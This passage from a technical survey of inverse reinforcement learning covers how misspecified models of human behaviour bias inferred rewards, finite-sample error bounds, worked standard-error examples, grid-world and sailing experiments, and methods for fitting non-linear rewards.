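Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when a wrong model does no harm, given unlimited data. The demonstrator turns its reward R into behaviour g(R), while the observer assumes the model f and finds a reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R). The model is robust if R′ is always equivalent to R, in a sense the observer chooses beforehand. A natural choice is to count two rewards as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order.

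They prove that a model which would recover an equivalent reward without misspecification remains robust only if the demonstrator acts as the model would act under some equivalent reward. They also prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when one turns into the other through three kinds of change:

- potential shaping;
- multiplication by a positive constant;
- shifting reward between possible next states without changing its average.

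A wrong β passes this test because it only rescales the fitted weights. It does cause harm, however, if the observer fixes one weight at its known true value and fits the others, or if β varies between states. The wrong discount factor in our example fails the test because the fitted and true weights imply different choices about the detour of four cells.

Under this strict standard, even a tiny change in the ranking counts as a failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a follow-up by the same two authors, examines the size of the error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also study the size of the error, both mathematically and experimentally.

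### How far small mistakes can move the reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) compares two maximum likelihood estimates from the same traces, one using the demonstrator's true choice rule and the other using the rule the observer assumes. It measures the difference between the rules by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the rules are identical.

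Their first theorem shows that, when actions are continuous, even a small divergence can produce very different reward estimates. For any set of traces and any positive limit on the divergence, however small, they construct a demonstrator who stays within that limit in every state and under every reward, yet the squared distance between the two estimates exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate parameters. The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions, making those actions far more probable under the true reward than they are in the observer's model. Because the observer's model lacks this increase, it leads to a different reward. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and unlikely in practice, and it is hard to think of a human bias that would work this way.

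Their second theorem rules out such constructions by assuming that the log-probability of every action curves downwards in the parameters at a rate of at least c. Then

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where the average is over the states that the demonstrator visits. The constant c matters a great deal. For a two-way choice with β = 1, the curvature in x is p(1 − p). If the observer considers gaps of up to 1.386, c is 0.16, and a divergence of 0.01 can move the estimated gap by at most about 0.35. If the observer considers gaps of up to 5, c is 0.0066 and the limit rises to about 1.7. For nearly optimal demonstrators, the theorem therefore promises little.

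The assumption is also stricter than it looks when there are several weights. A choice from start A depends only on 3g − p, so its log-probability doesn't change as (g, p) moves in the direction (1, 3), and no positive c satisfies the assumption. Hong and colleagues assume that the traces determine the reward, but their curvature condition must hold for each state and action separately. Their experiments avoid this problem because each estimates a single number.

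They also bound the divergence itself for two kinds of mistake. If the demonstrator and the observer disagree about transition probabilities by at most Δ, measured as the sum of absolute differences, the divergence is at most

2mR_maxΔ/(1 − γ)²

where m is the number of actions and R_max the largest absolute reward. Take four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9, and a demonstrator who thinks moves fail 25% of the time when they fail 30% of the time. Then Δ is 0.1 and the bound is 80, although the divergence between two such policies can't exceed about 21. The bound for a wrong discount factor has a similar form. Both confirm that the divergence vanishes with the mistake, but neither gives a useful figure here.

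The experiments are more encouraging. In three grid worlds with a 30% chance of slipping, Hong and colleagues varied how much the demonstrator underestimated that chance or undervalued the future, and small divergences always came with small reward errors. They found the same in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing game, where the observer had to infer the landing pad's location. They also trained a policy to imitate ten human players, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The observer's model started as near-optimal play, and as Hong and colleagues blended it towards this human policy, the reward error fell steadily.

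But the blend ends at the exact policy that generated the data, and a researcher improving a model of human behaviour doesn't have that policy to aim for. The results are also compatible with those of Chan and colleagues, who studied biases that could change behaviour drastically. A nearly correct model can give a nearly correct reward, but treating a very short-sighted person as Boltzmann-rational is a large error.

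### Behaviour alone cannot reveal the bias

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer cannot infer both the bias and the reward without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, the rule that turns rewards into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, since a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

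Observing the person in more environments helps with potential shaping but may not help here. In every environment, a person who plans well and hates puddles acts exactly like one who loves puddles and always picks what they consider worst. Drawing on a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever policy a learner adopts, some compatible reward makes it lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

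The usual remedy for such ambiguity is to prefer simple explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and the reward, and find that several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person has no preferences, and the planner always produces the observed behaviour.
- The person is paid 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and greedily collects it.
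- The person is charged 1 for the same actions, and greedily seeks losses.

Reversing both the planner and the reward of a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. These results rest on the mild assumption that operations such as negation are short in the programming language used. Armstrong and Mindermann further conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Even if this conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to tell a reward from its opposite.

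The likelihood depends on β and θ only through their product, so reversing the sign of β and of every weight in θ fits any traces equally well. Maximum likelihood IRL resolves this ambiguity by the convention that β is positive, which amounts to assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann call such an assumption normative, because no observation of behaviour can establish it.

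The later experiments do not refute this argument, since they rely on the kind of assumption it requires. Chan and colleagues tell the observer what type of bias to expect, and Hong and colleagues start from a model close to the truth. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from demonstrations across similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge. According to Chan and colleagues, the benefit over a Boltzmann model was very limited, which Shah's team attributed to the brittleness of its deep learning model.

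### Learning when no demonstrator is optimal

Another option is to assume a limit on how badly each demonstrator performs, which requires no model of the errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward under which each demonstrator's value is within a declared amount of the best achievable value.

Suppose the true weights are −1 for ground and −4.55 for a puddle, and the observer knows the first. One demonstrator always wades from A, which loses 1.55 compared with going round. Another always goes round from B, which loses 0.45. Both make the wrong choice every time. If the observer knows that the first loses at most 2 and the second at most 1, then

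−3 − p ≤ 2 and p + 5 ≤ 1

so the puddle weight lies between −5 and −4. Maximum likelihood with both weights free would treat the two choices as good ones. They are separated, and gradient ascent would head in the direction (1, 4), towards a walker who likes ground and likes puddles four times as much.

Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of remaining rewards. Kim and colleagues prove two bounds on how far the truly optimal policy can fall short under any reward still in the set. The first is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small declared loss. The second is small even without a good demonstrator, provided that there are enough demonstrators with different weaknesses to rule out every badly wrong reward and that the declared losses are close to the real ones.

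They tested the second case on 20-by-20 grids with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, with zero being perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the average shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum entropy method that fitted one reward to all the traces with β fixed at 1, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. This is weak evidence against likelihood methods in general, because a likelihood that modelled which shortcuts each demonstrator knew would have been a much stronger competitor.

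Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model on arithmetic problems that required calling software tools, using five demonstrators who had each mastered one tool. The learned scores ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum entropy method. A constant reward would have achieved 50%, so the maximum entropy method's scores tended to favor the nearly correct answer.

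This approach depends heavily on the declared limits. If the observer in our example declares a loss of at most 0.4 for the second demonstrator instead of 1, the puddle weight must be −4.6 or lower, which excludes the true value. Limits that are too loose allow too many rewards, including a constant one, which makes every demonstrator optimal. Kim and colleagues choose among the remaining rewards by maximising the demonstrators' average lead over a poor baseline policy. When the true limits are unknown, they suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while watching performance on validation data, but acknowledge that a more principled method is still missing.

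## How many traces are needed for a linear reward

The twenty walks gave weights of −0.90 for ground and −4.07 for a puddle, but another twenty walks by the same walker would give somewhat different numbers. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. It is calculated from the curvature of the log-likelihood. A sharply curved log-likelihood falls quickly as the weights move away from the estimate, so the standard error is small.

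### Standard errors for the twenty walks

Each start gives an estimate of one log-odds. Let x_A be 3g − p and x_B be 5g − p, the values whose estimates were 1.386 and −0.405. If a share q of n walkers goes round, the variance of the estimated log-odds is about 1/(nq(1 − q)):

var(x_A) = 1/(10 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.625

var(x_B) = 1/(10 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.417

The weights are combinations of these two numbers, g = (x_B − x_A)/2 and p = 1.5x_B − 2.5x_A. The walks from the two starts are independent, so the variances add, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient:

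var(g) = (0.417 + 0.625)/4 = 0.26

var(p) = 1.5² × 0.417 + 2.5² × 0.625 = 4.84

The standard errors are the square roots of the variances, so the ground weight is −0.90 ± 0.51 and the puddle weight is −4.07 ± 2.20. With more weights, we do the same calculation by inverting the curvature matrix of the negative log-likelihood and taking the square roots of the inverse's diagonal entries.

An interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate covers the true value about 95% of the time in large samples. For ground, it runs from −1.9 to 0.1, so the twenty walks do not quite rule out a walker who is indifferent to ground. Variances shrink as 1/n, so with 2,000 walks in the same proportions, the standard errors would be a tenth as large, at 0.051 and 0.22.

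The two errors are almost perfectly correlated (0.97), so a sample that makes ground look too unpleasant also makes puddles look too unpleasant. The ratio of the weights, 4.5 ± 0.6, is therefore estimated much more precisely than either weight. This ratio is the length of detour, in ground cells, at which the walker would be indifferent between the routes. Reducing its standard error to 0.1 takes about 700 walks, and doing the same for the puddle weight takes about 9,700.

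The formula is less reliable with only twenty walks. If the fitted weights were the true ones, all ten walkers would make the same choice from at least one start in about 11% of repetitions, and the estimated weights would then be infinite. The formula also assumes that the walks are independent. If the data came from ten walkers who each repeated their first choice once, the standard errors should be about 1.4 times as large.

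### Different starts, different precision

Precision depends on more than the number of walks. Suppose the observer keeps ten walks from A, where the detour crosses 3 ground cells, but can choose the length of the detour from the second start. The fitted weights equal the true weights.

| Detour from second start | Share going round there | Error of ground weight | Error of puddle weight |
|---|---|---|---|
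| 4 cells | 62% | 1.02 | 3.72 |
| 5 cells | 40% | 0.51 | 2.20 |
| 7 cells | 10% | 0.33 | 1.59 |
| 12 cells | 0.1% | 0.99 | 3.15 |

The choice with a detour of 4 cells is nearly the same as with a detour of 3, so the observer would need more than five times as many walks to match the puddle error from a detour of 7. A detour of 12 cells is so long that almost everyone wades. Ten walks from there would usually all be the same, so the errors in the last row are meaningful only for much larger samples.

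### Faster convergence from curvature

For longer problems, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove guarantees that hold for finite numbers of traces. Their proofs are for min-max IRL, which gives the same weights as maximum likelihood when transitions are deterministic. The constants below are for β = 1.

They measure errors in behaviour by the trajectory-level KL divergence. This is the average, over the demonstrator's own traces, of how much lower the fitted model's log-probability is than the true one. They measure errors in the weights by multiplying the squared error in each direction by the curvature in that direction, a measure called the curvature norm. Both errors are at most a constant times

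D log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(λn²)

with probability at least 1 − δ, once n is large enough. Here B is the greatest length that a trace's total features can have, and λ is the smallest curvature in any direction. D is the effective dimension, which equals the number of weights d if transitions are deterministic and the model is well-specified, meaning that it contains the process that generated the traces. The second term soon becomes negligible, so both errors fall as 1/n.

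The proof uses the fact that the traces affect the min-max loss only through their average features. With n traces, the sampling error in this average typically shrinks as 1/√n. This error adds a linear term to the loss, which shifts its minimum. The curvature of the loss limits the shift, so the error in the weights also shrinks as 1/√n. The excess loss is at most the product of the two errors, so it shrinks as 1/n.

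This argument requires that the curvature not shrink too much between the true weights and the estimate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it changes by at most a factor of exp(A × distance), where A limits how far the choices in one trace can move its total features from their expected value.

According to their summary of the literature, which cites Syed and Schapire, Zeng and colleagues, and their own earlier work, previous bounds on the excess loss fell only as 1/√n and grew with the square of the horizon (the number of steps in a trace). A hundred times the data divides a 1/√n bound by ten and the new 1/n bound by a hundred. Since the squared weight error behaves like the excess loss, the old rate would divide the weight error by only about three, whereas the new one divides it by ten, as in the walking example. One of their earlier results on recovering the weights also required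 the demonstrator to cover all states, a condition the new theorems drop.

To apply the long-run version to the walks, we treat one walk from A followed by one from B as a single trace. Leaving aside the goal weight, n is 10 and d is 2, so the expected KL divergence is about d/(2n), or 0.1 per pair of walks. It would be the same for detours of 4 and 7 cells, although the puddle weight is more than twice as uncertain with the first. The number of weights determines how quickly predictions improve for walks of the kind already seen. How quickly the weight estimates improve also depends on the choice of starts.

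### What the theorem requires

The theorem assumes independent traces of a fixed length, no discounting, and a reward that is linear in known, bounded features. The observer must know the transition probabilities and β, and must find the exact minimum of the loss. The traces must also determine every weight. If they don't, the result still holds for the combinations of weights they do determine, with λ replaced by the smallest nonzero curvature.

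If the demonstrator does not follow the soft model, the estimate approaches the best-fitting weights at the same 1/n rate. Standard errors then need a correction, because the inverse curvature alone no longer gives the right variance. The corrected formula is

H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n

where H is the curvature matrix of the loss and G is the covariance of the traces' total features.

The required minimum number of traces can be enormous. The more demanding of the proof's two conditions for our example is roughly

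n ≥ 20A²D log(2/δ)/λ

For a pair of walks, A is 8.25, the distance between the feature totals of going round twice and wading twice, and λ is 0.0196. The formula then requires about 510,000 pairs for 95% confidence. Counting ground in units of four cells lowers this to about 105,000, even though the change of units doesn't change any prediction, so the figure reflects the method of proof. The ordinary standard errors become accurate with far fewer pairs.

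A second version of the theorem sets no minimum number of walks, but its constants are larger. If the observer limits the length of the weight vector to 5, the bound on the KL divergence is multiplied by about 82 and the bound on the squared weight error by about 6,800. Both versions are useful for showing how the number of walks needed grows with the number of weights, the flatness of the likelihood and the randomness of the environment, but neither is a practical way to decide how many walks to record.

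### Long horizons and random moves

For a deterministic environment and a well-specified model, the leading term is d/n regardless of trace length. Longer traces can improve the estimate of the weights, because each contains more choices, which add curvature. The horizon still affects the minimum number of traces, because the feature total over T steps can grow in proportion to T, and A can be as large as twice that total. With random transitions, the general bound on A has a further factor of T, which can raise the minimum by a factor of up to T².

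Random transitions also raise the effective dimension of min-max IRL, because it fits the weights to chance outcomes as well as to the demonstrator's choices. Suppose a coin toss decides where each walker starts. Min-max IRL uses the known odds of one half, so it compares the recorded features with those expected from an even split. If 12 of 20 walkers start at A, it adjusts the weights to account for the surplus. The effective dimension rises from 2 to 4.3, and with 20 walks the standard error of the puddle weight rises from 2.2 to 4.0. The observer can avoid this increase by using the recorded starts instead of the odds, but there is no such simple remedy for chance outcomes later in the trace.

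With maximum likelihood, by contrast, the effective dimension is d in the well-specified case, even when transitions are random. For this case, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give only a large-sample calculation for the weights, but they prove a finite-sample bound on the behaviour. The bound falls as d/n, up to a logarithmic factor, and holds for any number of traces. It uses the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of difference that never exceeds the KL divergence. If the model is wrong, the bound also includes the largest log-ratio, over all traces, between a trace's true probability and its probability under the best-fitting model, which can be infinite.

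The bound also assumes the observer has found the global maximum of the likelihood, which may not be concave. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any entropy-regularised method is both easy to compute and as data-efficient as maximum likelihood.

### No method can beat 1/n

The lower bound applies to every estimator, including one that is given the approximate true weights. For any small neighbourhood of a weight vector and any large enough n, there is some choice of true weights in that neighbourhood for which the estimator's squared error in the curvature norm is at least cd/n with probability at least one half.

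To prove it, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour place at least 8^d candidate weight vectors in a region whose width shrinks as 1/√n. The candidates are far enough apart that an accurate estimate would identify the true one, but too close together for n traces to provide enough information to identify it reliably. Therefore, no estimator can always be accurate.

When transitions are deterministic and the model is well-specified, the lower bound matches the upper bound for the weights in rate, up to logarithms, but not in constants. The proof's constant c is about 0.00014, which makes the lower bound about 7,000 times smaller than d/n, the large-sample average of the squared error. The lower bound therefore can't show that a given data set is too small, but it does rule out any method whose error falls as 1/n².

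### Errors that the curvature norm discounts

For a pair of walks, an error of length 1 has a squared curvature norm of 7.8 in the sharpest direction and only 0.02 in the flattest. A limit on this norm therefore allows an error about twenty times as long in the flattest direction, where the ground and puddle weights rise or fall together, as in the sharpest. To turn the guarantee into a limit on the ordinary squared error, the observer has to divide by λ, which is small exactly when some weights are hard to determine.

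The curvature norm approximately measures differences in behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, near the true weights, the KL divergence is between 0.37 and 0.72 times the squared norm. A guarantee that the weights are close in this norm therefore implies little more than that the fitted demonstrator produces similar traces in the same environment. If an agent will face a much longer detour or a new obstacle, its behaviour there may depend on a combination of weights that hardly affected the recorded choices, so the observer needs the standard error of that combination.

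### Vroman's 16-by-16 grid

The early experiments predate this theory and mostly measured behaviour. Vroman divided a 16-by-16 grid into 16 square regions and gave each region one feature, equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The true weights were random. An agent could move in four directions, but each move had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random one. Vroman cut off the demonstrator's traces after 60 steps. The experiment compared seven methods as the number of traces grew, with five repetitions.

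With enough traces, MLIRL and policy matching collected the most reward, and an apprenticeship method based on linear programming also did well. Methods that gave the recorded traces a higher likelihood mostly collected more reward too. These results are reasonable evidence that MLIRL was competitive on a small grid, but weak evidence against maximum causal entropy IRL, because it ran for only a tenth as many iterations as the others.

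The results give much less evidence about the weights, because Vroman did not report how far the fitted weights were from the true ones. The 16 features add up to 1 in every cell, so the traces could determine at most 15 independent combinations of the weights. The traces also came from the optimal policy, so the size of the fitted weights depends on when the fit stops. A policy can also score well on reward even when the weights are wrong. The region that maximum causal entropy IRL wrongly ranked first was second best under the true reward, so the learned policy still had a relatively high value.

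The grid illustrates why fitting a reward can save data. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, Foster and colleagues proved in 2024 that copying choice probabilities directly, without a reward, can also reach a rate of d/n, where d is the number of parameters in the policy. A policy with separate choice probabilities in each of the 256 cells has 768 free parameters, about fifty times as many as the 15 determined combinations of reward weights. The saving depends on the 16 regions accurately describing what the demonstrator wants.

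### Harder grids and a sailing boat

A random reward is an easy test. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) objected in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a method can often score well on such grids just by finding the goal. They built two grids in which the route matters. In one, the agent must follow a narrow passage past a pit to reach a slightly better corner. In the other, it must stay on rewarding paths to the goal.

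Ratia and colleagues compared maximum likelihood, using Boltzmann choice on optimal action values, with policy matching and with the game-theoretic method of Syed and Schapire. Maximum likelihood and policy matching both compare the demonstrator's action frequencies with the model's probabilities, but policy matching uses squared differences instead of logarithms. In the narrow passage, the demonstrator collected 0.996, maximum likelihood 0.987 and the other two methods more than 0.95. On the paths, all three methods came close to the demonstrator's 0.936. Maximum likelihood's results also varied least between runs, and the researchers attribute the other methods' variation mainly to local minima.

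The methods' results differed more clearly on the sailing task. A boat must reach a goal quickly while the wind changes at random. The reward has six features, five for the boat's direction relative to the wind and one for the delay when it changes tack. Sailing straight into the wind has a weight of −100,000, and the other weights lie between −1 and −4. Ratia and colleagues ran each method ten times with 5,120 traces per run, and tried three ways of calculating the derivatives of the action values.

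| Method | Full derivative | Optimal policy treated as fixed | One step of the recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −11.76 (93.9%) | −11.76 (93.9%) | −11.76 (94.5%) |
| Policy matching | −1,630 (90.9%) | −2,035 (91.1%) | −416 (93.9%) |
| Syed and Schapire | −15,440 (83.9%) | −395 (85.4%) | −16,814 (86.3%) |

Each cell gives the reward collected, then the percentage of states in which the learned policy chose the demonstrator's action. The demonstrator collected −11.76, so maximum likelihood matched its performance with every derivative. The one-step version took 35 seconds instead of 332.

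Two policies can agree with the demonstrator equally often and still collect very different rewards. Policy matching with the one-step derivative and maximum likelihood with a fixed policy both agreed with the demonstrator in 93.9% of states, but one collected a reward of −416 and the other −11.76. Ratia and colleagues traced most of the lost reward to a few wrong actions that sailed the boat into the wind.

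The sailing experiment did not include a comparison of the fitted weights with the true ones, and measuring the distance between them could have been misleading. The method fixes the total size of the weights at 1. On that scale, the weight for sailing into the wind makes up 99.99% of the true total, so an estimate could be very close to the true weights and still rank all the other directions wrongly. The sailing results are all for 5,120 traces, so they don't show how few would have been enough.

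### Mixed intentions on a highway

Vroman's other large comparison used only twelve traces of 60 steps each. They came from a simulated highway task in which a car passes other cars on three lanes and can also leave the road on either side. A person drove three traces in each of four styles, either avoiding or seeking collisions and either avoiding the roadside or being indifferent to it. The methods received the traces without style labels.

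Vroman sorted the traces into groups with expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating the probability that each trace belongs to each group and fitting a separate reward to each group, with the traces weighted by these probabilities. The test used a further trace, from a driver who avoids collisions but doesn't mind leaving the road. The learner averaged the groups' rewards, weighting each by how well it explained this trace, then planned with the average.

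The loss in value relative to that driver's own policy was 0.32 with MLIRL and 0.44 with maximum causal entropy IRL. Fitting a single reward to all twelve traces lost 1.45, as we'd expect from a wrong model, because some drivers aimed for the collisions that others avoided. The five other methods lost between 1.37 and 1.78 even with grouping. Policy matching, which had done as well as MLIRL on the 16-by-16 grid, lost 1.71.

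The comparison between the two best methods is less reliable, because maximum causal entropy IRL received longer traces than it had on the grid. Vroman reports standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.01 over ten runs, but the runs appear to have reused the same twelve traces. If so, these figures measure how much the result varies with the random starting point of the fit, not with the choice of traces.

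The losses again measure behaviour. Vroman gave the learner three features (speed, collisions and visits to the roadside) and the negation of each. Adding the same amount to the weights of a feature and its negation does not change any choice, so the learner could recover at most three combinations of the six weights, however many traces the drivers supplied.

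## Fitting rewards that are not linear in the features

A linear reward gives each feature the same weight wherever it occurs. It can't describe a driver who enjoys speed on an open road but avoids it near a police car, because "fast" would need two weights. Vroman points out that the best linear fit to a non-linear reward can still produce the right behaviour. But Vroman also built a small environment, the "AND" task, in which every linear reward leads to the wrong choice.

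### A choice that no linear reward explains

The "AND" task has ten states and two features, "red" and "striped". A state is worth 1 if it is both red and striped, and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator can go right, up, left or down in the first state, and has only one action in every other state. Any action has a 10% chance of sending the demonstrator back to the first state.

If we ignore these slips, each choice commits the demonstrator to a loop of states. Let x be the weight of red and y the weight of striped, and let γ = 0.9.

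| Choice | States in the loop | Linear value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | red, striped | 4.737x + 4.263y | 0 |
| Up | striped, red | 4.263x + 4.737y | 0 |
| Left | white only | 0 | 0 |
| Down | white, white, red and striped | 2.690(x + y) | 2.690 |

The values of right and up average 4.5(x + y). If x + y is positive, this is more than 2.69(x + y), so at least one of the two has a higher value than down. If x + y is negative, left has a higher value than down, and if it is zero, down at best ties with left. So no weights make down the single best action. The slips lower the coefficients 4.5 and 2.69 to about 4.05 and 2.15, and the argument still holds.

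The dissertation derives the same conclusion from three inequalities, one of which is misprinted. Down beats up only if y < −0.77x, but the dissertation gives the condition as y < 0.09x. No weights satisfy all three inequalities with either the correct or the misprinted condition.

Even the best linear reward predicts the choices here barely better than chance. Suppose every recorded choice is down. With β = 1, the best linear weights are about −0.033 each, and they assign probability 25.2% to down, compared with 25% for a random choice. The most probable action under these weights is left, at 30%. More traces would not improve the fit, because the true reward is not linear in the features.

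### Adding a product of features

The simplest remedy is a third feature, the product of the first two, which equals 1 only where a state is both red and striped:

r = x·red + y·striped + z·(red × striped)

The value of down becomes 2.69(x + y + z), and the weights 0, 0 and 1 reproduce the true reward exactly. The reward is no longer linear in the original features, but it is still linear in its weights, and the results on concavity, identification and standard errors require only the latter. In the "AND" task the rank is now 3, so unlimited traces from a demonstrator who sometimes errs would determine all three weights.

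With enough products, a weighted sum can express any function of on/off features. For example, "red or striped but not both" is red + striped − 2(red × striped). But ten on/off features have 1,023 products, counting the features themselves, and 64 features have 2,016 pairs alone. The error in predicted behaviour grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so adding every product can require far more traces than adding only the right one to reach the same error.

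An observer who knows which features interact should add the products of those features as new features and keep using the linear method, and should turn to the other methods when the interactions are unknown.

### Modular IRL line by line

Vroman's extension of MLIRL, modular IRL, hands the form of the reward over to an ordinary regression program. The observer picks the program, which might fit a straight line, a decision tree or a neural network. The algorithm then runs as follows:

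1. Start with a function h that gives every state a reward of 0.
2. Set the reward of each state to r(s) = h(φ(s)), where φ(s) is the state's list of features.
3. Run K of MLIRL's averaged backups to get the choice probabilities π.
4. Add up log π(a|s) over all recorded choices to get the log-likelihood L.
5. Compute the derivative of L with respect to the reward of each state.
6. Add α times this derivative to each state's reward, which gives new rewards r′(s).
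7. Run the regression program on the pairs (φ(s), r′(s)), one pair for each state. Call the fitted function h and go back to line 2.

The algorithm outputs the latest h after a set number of rounds. Line 5 uses the same derivative formulas as MLIRL but treats every state as its own feature. Lines 5 and 6 ignore the real features, so after line 6 two states with identical features may have different rewards. Line 7 restores the link between features and rewards. Vroman likens the procedure to projected gradient methods, which take an unconstrained step and then return to the set of allowed solutions.

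We can follow the first round on the "AND" task. One ten-state layout that fits the values above has two states on each of the right, up and left loops and three on the down loop. Suppose the observer records a single move down, with β = 1 and no slips.

| Part of the environment | Features of its states | Derivative of L for each state |
|---|---|---|
| First state | white | 0 |
| Down loop | white; white; red and striped | 2.49; 2.24; 2.02 |
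| Right loop | red; striped | −1.18; −1.07 |
| Up loop | striped; red | −1.18; −1.07 |
| Left loop | white; white | −1.18; −1.07 |

The first white state on the way down gets the largest increase, because the demonstrator reaches it soonest. A regression tree sorts examples into leaves using yes-or-no questions about their features, then predicts the average for each leaf. With a leaf for each combination of features, its predictions are proportional to 2.02 for red and striped, 0.50 for white, and −1.13 for red alone or striped alone. Down is already the best action under these rewards.

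A least-squares linear fit to the same ten points has a weight of about −0.11 on each feature and a constant of 0.06. Left is the best action under this fit, as it was under the best linear weights.

The size of the regression problem depends on the number of states, so it has only ten examples here however many traces the observer records. Vroman found that regression programs with a built-in preference for simple functions can stall in this situation. They treat the small differences from line 6 as chance and return the same function as before. (Two theorems about the algorithm belong with the guarantees in the next section.)

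### Parity on an 8-by-8 grid

Vroman first checked that modular IRL performs as well as MLIRL when the reward is linear. The test used an 8-by-8 version of the 16-by-16 grid from the previous section, again with 16 square regions. Each region had a 10% chance of a positive weight between 0 and 1, and otherwise a weight of 0. Vroman discarded rewards with fewer than two non-zero weights. MLIRL, modular IRL with linear regression and modular IRL with a regression tree each ran for 1,000 rounds, and Vroman averaged the results over 100 runs. All three approached the best achievable reward as the number of traces grew.

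For linear regression, algebra predicts this result. Let g be the list of derivatives from line 5 and Φ the matrix with one row of features per state. By the chain rule, MLIRL changes the weights by αΦᵀg. Modular IRL with plain least squares changes them by

α(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀg

Both changes are zero at the same weights, so the two algorithms can stop at the same points. On this grid, each feature equals 1 in four cells and no two features overlap, so a modular step is a quarter of an MLIRL step. A tree with one leaf per region would take the same step, since it also averages over the region's four cells. The comparison is therefore a useful check that the program works, but it was very unlikely to show a difference in quality.

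MLIRL took 40 seconds, while modular IRL with linear regression took 120. Vroman says the modular versions are slow because they call Weka, an external library of regression programs. The modular algorithm also has to differentiate with respect to 64 state rewards instead of 16 weights, which takes more computation as the environment grows.

### Features made by boosting and by regression trees

Modular IRL was not the first method to fit non-linear rewards. In 2007, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, extended the maximum margin planning of 2006 to non-linear costs, or negative rewards. Their method, MMPBoost, adds a new feature in each round:

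- It fits linear weights to the current features and plans the cheapest path, with a discount for leaving the demonstrated one.
- It labels the places on the planned path +1 and those on the demonstrated path −1.
- It trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their basic features.
- It applies the classifier to every place on the map and adds the output as a new feature.

The new feature marks what the planner wrongly found attractive, so a positive cost on it pushes the next plan towards the demonstration.

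Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on real terrain. In one experiment, a person drew paths on an overhead photograph, and the basic features were the image's brightness and five blurred versions of it. The best linear cost was almost uniform, so its planner drew nearly straight lines. When boosting used small regression trees as the classifiers, the first feature it added was largely a road detector. In another experiment, the method learned local obstacle avoidance from 301 examples of an operator driving a large robot. After a few rounds, its average loss was clearly lower than that of a system engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. The learned system started from the engineers' features, so the result is stronger evidence that boosting can add to good features than that it can replace them.

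Boosting works less well when most features are irrelevant. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) proposed an alternative called FIRL, which alternates between two steps. The first assigns each state its own reward, keeping the rewards as close as possible to what the current features can express while making the demonstrator's choices optimal. The second fits a regression tree to those rewards and turns each leaf into a new feature, which is a conjunction such as "near a police car and not in the left lane".

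FIRL closely resembles modular IRL with a tree, because both alternate between choosing a free reward for each state and regressing those rewards on the features. They differ mainly in how they treat mistakes in the recorded choices. FIRL requires those choices to be optimal, whereas modular IRL only adjusts the rewards to make them more probable.

On a simulated highway, Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with boosting for a driver who speeds except in the right lane.

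| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0% | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, starting from one relevant feature | 24.1% | 2.41 |
| MMPBoost, starting from all features | 27.2% | 1.07 |
| Linear maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 1.07 |

Boosting did no better than the linear method when it started from all the features. Levine and colleagues explain that its classifiers use only two paths, the demonstrated one and the planned one, while FIRL uses every state. When boosting started from one well-chosen feature, the learned driver's average speed was exactly right, but it still sometimes sped in the right lane, so matching this summary of the behaviour did not show that the method had found the rule.

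In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Choi and Kim kept the conjunctions but replaced the requirement of optimality with a likelihood. They used a prior that favours short lists of short conjunctions, then sampled from the posterior over both the list and its weights. Their reward is linear in the conjunctions, so this amounts to an automatic search for product features.

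### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process describes the reward through similarity instead of a formula: states with similar features probably have similar rewards. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), built an algorithm called GPIRL on this idea. For two different states i and j, the covariance between their rewards is, apart from a small correction,

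k(i,j) = v exp(−½ Σ wₖ (difference in feature k)²)

where the sum runs over features, v sets the overall size of the rewards and wₖ is the relevance of feature k. A feature with zero relevance has no effect on the reward. If its relevance is large, states that differ in that feature can have unrelated rewards.

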